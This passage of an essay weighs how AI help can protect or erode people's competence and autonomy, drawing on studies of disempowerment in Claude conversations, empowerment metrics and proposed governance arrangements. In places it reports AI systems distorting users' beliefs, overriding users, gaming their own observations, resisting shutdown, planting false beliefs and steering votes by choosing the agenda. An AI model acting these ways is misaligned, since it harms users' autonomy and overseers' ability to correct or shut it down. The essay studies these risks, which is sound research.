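If answers are so easy to influence, an AI might do better to ignore them and watch what people do. Economists often infer what people want from what they buy. If Nora could have violin lessons whenever she liked and never took one, the AI might conclude that she didn't need them.

Deci and Ryan think psychological needs don't work like hunger. A lack of satisfaction can make people seek what they are missing, so lonely people may look for company, and people who feel ineffective may try to improve. But when something actively thwarts a need, people often make fewer direct attempts to satisfy it. They may comply, rebel or become helpless, and these reactions can perpetuate themselves.

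Someone who isn't looking for a challenge may already have plenty of competence, or may have given up on it. Suppose a teacher mocked a boy's singing every week for a year, and he now turns down every invitation to sing. An AI that followed his choices would stop inviting him, though he might benefit more from singing than anyone else in his class.

Nora's case is different because nobody has mocked her. Deci and Ryan's account gives some reason to expect her to seek competence. But she has never mastered anything, so she may not know what she would be looking for, and learning the violin is hard long before it is enjoyable. The AI also decides what else to offer her that evening, and it can make almost any choice unlikely by offering something more tempting.

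### What users of Claude approve of

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence about what people choose and approve of when an AI is willing to decide for them. Its four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower a user. The AI might distort her beliefs about reality, for instance by agreeing that her colleagues are spying on her. She might leave her moral judgments to it, such as whether her boyfriend is a bad person. Or it might take over actions that should express her own values, for example by writing a message for her to send him word for word.

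A small version of Claude screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. The researchers used the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what she did next.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

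The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message the AI had written, and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

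In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, and this was true of all three kinds. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were below average only when users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, and those users often expressed regret.

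An AI that learned from approval could learn to take over people's judgments, because they tend to like it at the time. But the study doesn't show that users approved because the AI took over. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, they rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left more of the judgment to them. They may also have been right to be pleased. A woman who can't face writing to her landlord may be glad if an AI writes the letter for her, and she may lose nothing by it.

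The classifications are rough as well. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels. Someone who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, collected 32 replies to each, and used the model to select the replies it rated highest. These were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so using the model wouldn't have made the problem much worse or fixed it.

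### Measuring what people can do

Another approach is to measure what people are able to do, and ignore both their answers and their approval. The best-known measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. *AvE* later made it a goal for machines that assist people. If a person in situation *s* takes a series of actions *A* and ends up in state *S*, then:

empowerment(*s*) = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

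*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H*(*S*) is how uncertain an observer would be about where the person will end up, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is how uncertain they would still be after learning what she did. The difference measures how much her actions determine the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she could assign probabilities to her possible actions.

Suppose Nora has two buttons, one for a train to the coast and one for a train to the mountains. If they always work, her empowerment is 1 bit. If each button sends her to the wrong place 10 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.53 bits. If the AI sends her to the coast whichever button she presses, her empowerment is zero, even if she wants to go there.

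*AvE* tested the idea on 20 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. An AI copilot could change their commands but couldn't see the landing site. The researchers rewarded one version of the copilot partly for how widely the craft's possible future positions varied, a simple stand-in for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with that version, compared with 17 per cent without the extra reward. The better copilot had learned to slow the craft down and keep it steady, which made it easier to steer.

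When the researchers gave this reward too much weight, though, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and kept the craft hovering. The reward favoured hovering because a craft in the air can still go anywhere, and landing removes those options.

A woman who has a baby or spends ten years on the violin can do fewer other things, so an AI that maximised her empowerment might discourage her from both. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this as perhaps the main risk of the approach, because pursuing one goal may limit a person's capacity to pursue others. It also says that an AI able to restrict its own observations might do so to get a high score.

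The formula also doesn't measure how much the options matter. Ten lamps that Nora can switch on and off separately give her 10 bits of empowerment, while deciding whether to marry gives her only 1. An AI could therefore raise her total by installing more lamps.

Heitzig and Potham's measure, based on the goals a person can reach, deals with part of this by allowing for people's mistakes. Suppose Nora picks what she wants 88 per cent of the time from two options, 60 per cent from six and 28 per cent from twenty. By their formula, she has more power with six options than with two or twenty, so the AI has no reason to overwhelm her with choices. But they expect their AI would usually stop people from destroying it, because those people would lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals.

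Helping one person can also take power from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a small grid with movable boxes. Researchers trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

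An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal was sometimes much worse for the bystander. When it could freeze the bystander, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts. Training the assistant to increase both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where there had been a problem, but the user then achieved less.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to fill in text that a language model could easily predict, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an untrained assistant whose suggestions were capped at a fixed length. Participants also accepted more of its suggestions and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

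This seems a sensible way to divide the work for an experienced programmer, but it could deprive a beginner of the practice she needs. A language model can easily predict a simple loop, but she may learn to program by writing fifty of them. Predictability is also only a rough substitute for empowerment, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge.

Many later projects, including this one, replace the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour, which is easier to calculate. If Nora practises the violin every evening without fail, an observer learns nothing new from her choice of how to spend the evening, so this measure counts that choice as giving her no empowerment. An AI could then raise her score by making her practise less regularly.

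### Scoring chatbots on agency

Researchers can also score the AI's behaviour without measuring the person. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbot models on six behaviours that they think support human agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Each behaviour has 500 tests. One language model wrote the users' messages, and another scored the replies.

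The tests of learning relate most closely to the need for competence. In one, a statistics student asks a chatbot to help her understand a puzzling result without explaining it directly. The chatbot starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving the complete answer, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for being confusing. The average score across the learning tests was only 33.5 per cent. Chatbots typically explained the steps in detail and then stated the answer anyway.

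No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In that test, the simulated user has an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, which the chatbot is supposed to respect. Newer models weren't always better. Some versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

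Some of the six behaviours are debatable. A chatbot loses points for making an important decision even when the user has asked it to, although a user who willingly defers may still be acting autonomously. People also disagree about how well a given reply supports agency. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, their scores matched one another less closely than the scoring model's scores matched their average.

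Each test is one message and one reply, so a high score doesn't show that anyone became more capable. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as targets. A chatbot trained to maximise them might start withholding answers from people who only wanted to know when the next bus leaves. The learning tests wouldn't detect this, because every user in them has asked for guidance instead of the answer.

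## Arrangements that leave people room to act

An AI that meant to leave people something to do couldn't help with everything, but if it refused all help, people would have to work out even routine things like bus times for themselves. It would need a policy on which help to give, and one difficult case is useful for comparing such policies.

Suppose Nora, who has grown up with an AI that does everything for her, takes up boatbuilding. After two years she finishes a small wooden sailing boat and plans to cross a bay in it alone on Saturday. On Friday night the AI notices that the glue in one seam never set. It predicts that the seam will open two miles out and the boat will sink, and that Nora has a 1-in-50 chance of drowning. She hasn't asked anyone to check the hull.

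### What the minimum covers

One arrangement guarantees everyone a minimum and leaves the rest to them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a very small minimum, in which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would keep the peace between countries and do little else. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival that threatened the peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Each country would still deal with individual murders itself.

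This guarantees security but not food or medicine, so people would still have problems to solve. That would protect their competence only if they didn't hand those problems to other AIs. The night watchman would allow other AIs as long as they were safe, so a country could use them to provide everything its citizens needed. A commenter on the essay lists gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI, among the dangers that would remain.

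A more generous minimum would include food, housing and medical care. Beyond that level, people could still get good at things, run their own lives and help their friends. But a minimum made up only of goods may leave out rights that goods can't replace. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), an economic model of a world with superintelligent AI, describes each person's situation as a pair (*x*, *a*), where *x* is her goods and *a* is her autonomy rights. A right is "non-fungible" if no change in *x* could make up for losing it. If the right to refuse medical treatment is non-fungible, an AI that took it away couldn't compensate anyone with a bigger house. We can't tell from the definition which rights are non-fungible, but if any are, the minimum should include them.

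The night watchman would do nothing about Nora's boat, because one sailor doesn't threaten world peace. An AI that guaranteed survival would rescue her but let the boat sink, and she would lose two years of work. She might also have been less careful with the glue if she had known that rescue was certain. The boat may be the most important thing she has ever made, so losing it could leave her heartbroken even if the AI met all its guarantees.

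### Rules without exceptions

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could improve the rules of the world instead of guaranteeing results. He takes the idea from the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. The usual justification for doing so, even though later judges ought to know more, is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know what the courts will do. On this view, judges need to make the world predictable enough for people to improve their own lives, even if it isn't perfect.

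Yudkowsky doesn't say which rules he would change. An AI might arrange for wounds never to become infected, or for wood glue to turn blue once it had set. Each rule would apply to everyone in the same way.

This arrangement is good for competence. Blue glue doesn't build the boat for Nora, and what she learns about it now will still be true in ten years. The arrangement is also fairly good for autonomy, because nobody is steering her in particular. People would also have reason to rely on one another, since they couldn't ask the AI for favours.

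However, the rules would have to be simple enough to learn. Yudkowsky thinks modern law fails this test because nobody can know all of it. In a comment, he suggested that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Useful rules may be hard to keep that simple. "Nobody drowns" is two words, but applying it requires telling a drowning swimmer from a diver holding her breath. Another commenter objected that such rules might require an intelligence to run them, so people could end up living under an alien mind after all. Someone replied that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because they reason in similar ways. They conceded that a mind smarter than ours would be harder to predict.

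Under this arrangement the AI says nothing to Nora on Friday night. If glue turned blue when it set, she probably wouldn't have made the mistake. But if she overlooked the colour, the boat sinks and she may drown. The AI can't make an exception for her just because she is likeable. One commenter compares this to the law, under which a good person who carelessly drives into a loathsome but careful driver has to pay. Nora could lose much more than money, because she might die in an accident that the AI foresaw and could have prevented with one sentence. The AI would have stayed silent so that everyone else could go on relying on the rules.

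### Help that recedes

A good teacher adapts to each pupil and does less as the pupil improves. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) describes how an AI could do the same through augmented-reality glasses. The design, based partly on self-determination theory, gives the AI nine roles, three of which are meant to build competence.

If Nora were learning to make joints for a boat, the AI would begin as a Tutor. It would highlight the right tools and show her one step at a time, moving on only when she had finished each one. Later, as a Skill Builder, it might show her a faint outline of the finished joint and let her work out how to make it. It would hold back hints and vary the task so that she didn't just memorise it. Finally, as a Coach, it would remove the outline and give her problems containing plausible faults to find. It would intervene only if her work fell below a threshold of safety or quality,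 and would afterwards discuss with her what had happened.

Nora would know which role the AI was playing. She could pause it, overrule it or refuse the tests for a day. Piumsomboon also wants the AI to make clear to learners how much of a success was their own, so that they don't mistake its skill for theirs.

This kind of help can let a person's own work make more difference to the result, but the result may be worse. Suppose that as a beginner Nora makes 20 per cent of her boat's joints watertight, and the AI fixes 90 per cent of the others. That makes 92 per cent watertight. If she had done nothing, 90 per cent would have been watertight, so her work adds only 2 percentage points. A few years later she gets 80 per cent right, and the AI fixes only 10 per cent of the others. Now 82 per cent are watertight, compared with 10 per cent if she did nothing. Her contribution has risen from 2 points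 to 72, but the share of joints that leak has also risen, from 8 per cent to 18.

The design also gives some attention to relatedness through another role, in which the AI helps people in a group understand one another and does nothing when they are getting along. Autonomy is harder to support because two of the design's principles can conflict. Help should fade as the learner improves, but the learner should also be able to overrule the AI. If Nora asked the Tutor to stay for good, it would have to either let her stop learning or refuse her request. Human teachers rarely face this choice because their pupils leave and then have to manage alone, whereas Nora's AI would always be available.

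Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole. Piumsomboon presents eight propositions about it as hypotheses, and acknowledges that there are few good ways to detect when a person's sense of competence is being frustrated. An AI could therefore withdraw help just as someone was about to give up. There is some evidence, though, that too much guidance has drawbacks. In an experiment on construction work that Piumsomboon cites, assistance that gave people little control reduced their workload but also made them feel less autonomous.

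A risk of drowning would presumably fall below the Coach's safety threshold, so the Coach would step in before Nora sailed. It might suggest that she test all her seams, and point to the bad one only if she missed it. She would lose a day and some pride, but keep the boat and learn something about glue. The greater harm would come later. If the Coach always spoke up before anything dangerous happened, she could take its silence to mean that the boat was safe, and she would have less reason to check.

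### Aims that people set for themselves

The arrangements so far leave it unclear who decides how much help is good for Nora. *Positive Alignment*, by researchers at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that she should decide. It distinguishes consented guidance, in which a person authorises an AI to help her act on her own deeper goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines those goals for her or enforces them.

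The advice could be the same in both cases. The paper compares guidance that a person has consented to with hiring a lawyer or a doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. Some people might choose an AI that just followed instructions, while others might choose one that held them to their long-term plans.

This arrangement is the best one for autonomy. Competence depends on what people ask for, and many participants in the fraction experiments asked for answers. *Positive Alignment* would count help as successful if a user finished a task and built the skills to do it alone or supervise it expertly. But if Nora only wanted a boat, an AI that insisted on teaching her would be imposing its own goal.

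What the AI does on Friday night depends on what Nora has authorised. If she has asked it to warn her whenever her life is in danger, it warns her. If she has told it never to comment on her boats, the case is much harder, because she may have said that two years ago with crooked planks in mind, not drowning. *Positive Alignment* raises the question of when an AI may resist what someone says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, but doesn't answer it.

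The AI could ask Nora whether she wanted it to check the hull. If it asked only when something was wrong, though, the question would itself be a warning. To avoid this, it could ask every sailor before every voyage. Nora could then say no, and sailing without a check would be her own choice. The drawback is that she might drown because she answered in a hurry.

### Deciding together

If Nora has never told the AI what she wants, it needs a default. That default affects other people, because her neighbours may have to go out and look for her, and next week she may take their children sailing. The town could vote on whether the AI should inspect every boat that leaves the harbour, and Nora would have to accept the decision even if she had voted against it.

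Private hobbies don't give people this kind of influence. Nora can build a boat alone, but she needs other townspeople to settle the harbour rules. An AI could probably write better rules than the town would, but then the townspeople wouldn't have governed themselves. Governing themselves would also make them need one another, because an AI couldn't take their seats in the assembly without ending self-government.

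Each person has more influence in a smaller group. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote has about an 8 per cent chance of deciding the result in an assembly of 101 people, and about a 0.8 per cent chance in a town of 10,001 voters. People can also persuade one another more easily in a small assembly. If the aim is to give people a sense of being effective, an AI should leave many decisions to small groups rather than put everything to a world vote.

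AI companies have already asked the public for rules. *Positive Alignment* describes how the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less bias on several social measures and did just as well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its rules where the public disagreed with them. It rejected some of the public's proposals as too risky.

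This is closer to consultation than to self-government, because the company made the final decision. The first project's results describe only the model, so they don't show whether taking part made anyone feel more capable or more in charge.

*Positive Alignment* suggests assemblies of people chosen by lot, which would clarify where groups disagree instead of forcing everyone to agree. Communities could adapt an AI to their own norms, and a group that disliked the result could make its own version and leave. This works well for an online forum, but a harbour town can't easily split up because its people share one harbour. In *Self++*, an AI would show a group information about its own behaviour, such as who was talking most, only if every member agreed. Giving everyone a veto protects individuals, but it could also let one sailor block any rule about inspections.

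The town would also have to be able to make mistakes. If the AI overrode every bad decision, the assembly would control only trivial matters, like a school council that picks the colour of the lockers. Advice could have much the same effect. *Positive Alignment* expresses the hope that AI will help groups deliberate and find compromises, but if everyone in town asked the same AI how to vote and did what it said, the AI would have made the decision.

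### The cost of holding back

All of these arrangements let people suffer in ways the AI could have prevented. If 10,000 people a year took a risk like Nora's, about 200 of them would die. It is hard to believe that anyone's sense of achievement is worth those deaths.

The AI rarely has to choose between letting someone die and taking over. If it tells Nora that the glue hasn't set, it may save her life while leaving the repair to her. So under any of these arrangements, an AI should at least warn people about serious and permanent harm, unless they have clearly refused such warnings. This could even be one of Yudkowsky's stable rules, as long as everyone got the same warnings. People might check their own work less carefully, but saving 200 lives matters much more.

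This answer doesn't work as well for smaller losses. The AI could warn Nora about a weak mast that would only snap in the harbour, and about every crooked plank. If it did, she would have nothing left to find out for herself. An AI that leaves people room to act therefore has to let them fail at things they care about, which will make some people miserable.

Letting someone fail is easiest to defend when she has asked for it and can change her mind. If Nora has said that she wants to find her own mistakes, an AI that lets the mast snap is respecting her wishes. It is much harder to defend an AI that lets the mast snap because it thinks failure will help her flourish. The AI could easily be wrong about her. She might learn a lot about masts, or she might decide that she is hopeless and never build anything again. The least skilled people would also fail most often, so they would suffer most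 of the harm.

### Still the AI's design

Even if people choose how much help they get, the AI has chosen to let them. In Yudkowsky's example of the $250 gift, the AI left you to earn your own money only after predicting how much you would make. An AI could similarly predict how the harbour town's assembly would vote on every possible agenda, and then suggest the agenda that led to the rule it preferred. This would let the AI choose the result without anyone interfering with a vote.

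Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people couldn't be free under a superintelligence, even if it asked what they wanted and did it. In his view, people are free under a power only if they can hold it in check and, ultimately, overthrow it. He doubts that anyone could build an AI that could never want to act against us, and warns that locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes in its idea of our interests. He concludes that we have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

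Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give us reason to want God not to exist, because God would be more powerful than the AI and no easier to overthrow. Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject some step of Sparrow's argument. Luck also points out that Pettit, whose theory Sparrow relies on, once suggested that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

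This reply is awkward for believers who agree with Sparrow, but not for someone who would rather live without either master. The God Luck discusses is perfectly good by definition, while an AI would be only as good as its designers managed to make it. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to build the AI, but it doesn't affect Sparrow's argument, because he thinks even a kind master takes away our freedom.

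A more practical reply is that people always make choices within limits they didn't set, such as gravity or their first language. It seems to matter more whether someone is using the limits to steer people, and whether people can change them.

The night watchman does fairly well on the first point, because it has no view about how anyone should live. The major powers would also agree on its duties before anyone built it, so humans would set the original limits. The night-watchman essay would let people amend those duties or retire the AI only if all the major powers agreed, and the AI would block any other attempt to shut it down. This would protect everyone from a group that tried to seize control of the AI. But it could also leave Nora's grandchildren stuck with rules that nearly everyone wanted to change, because one powerful government liked them as they were.
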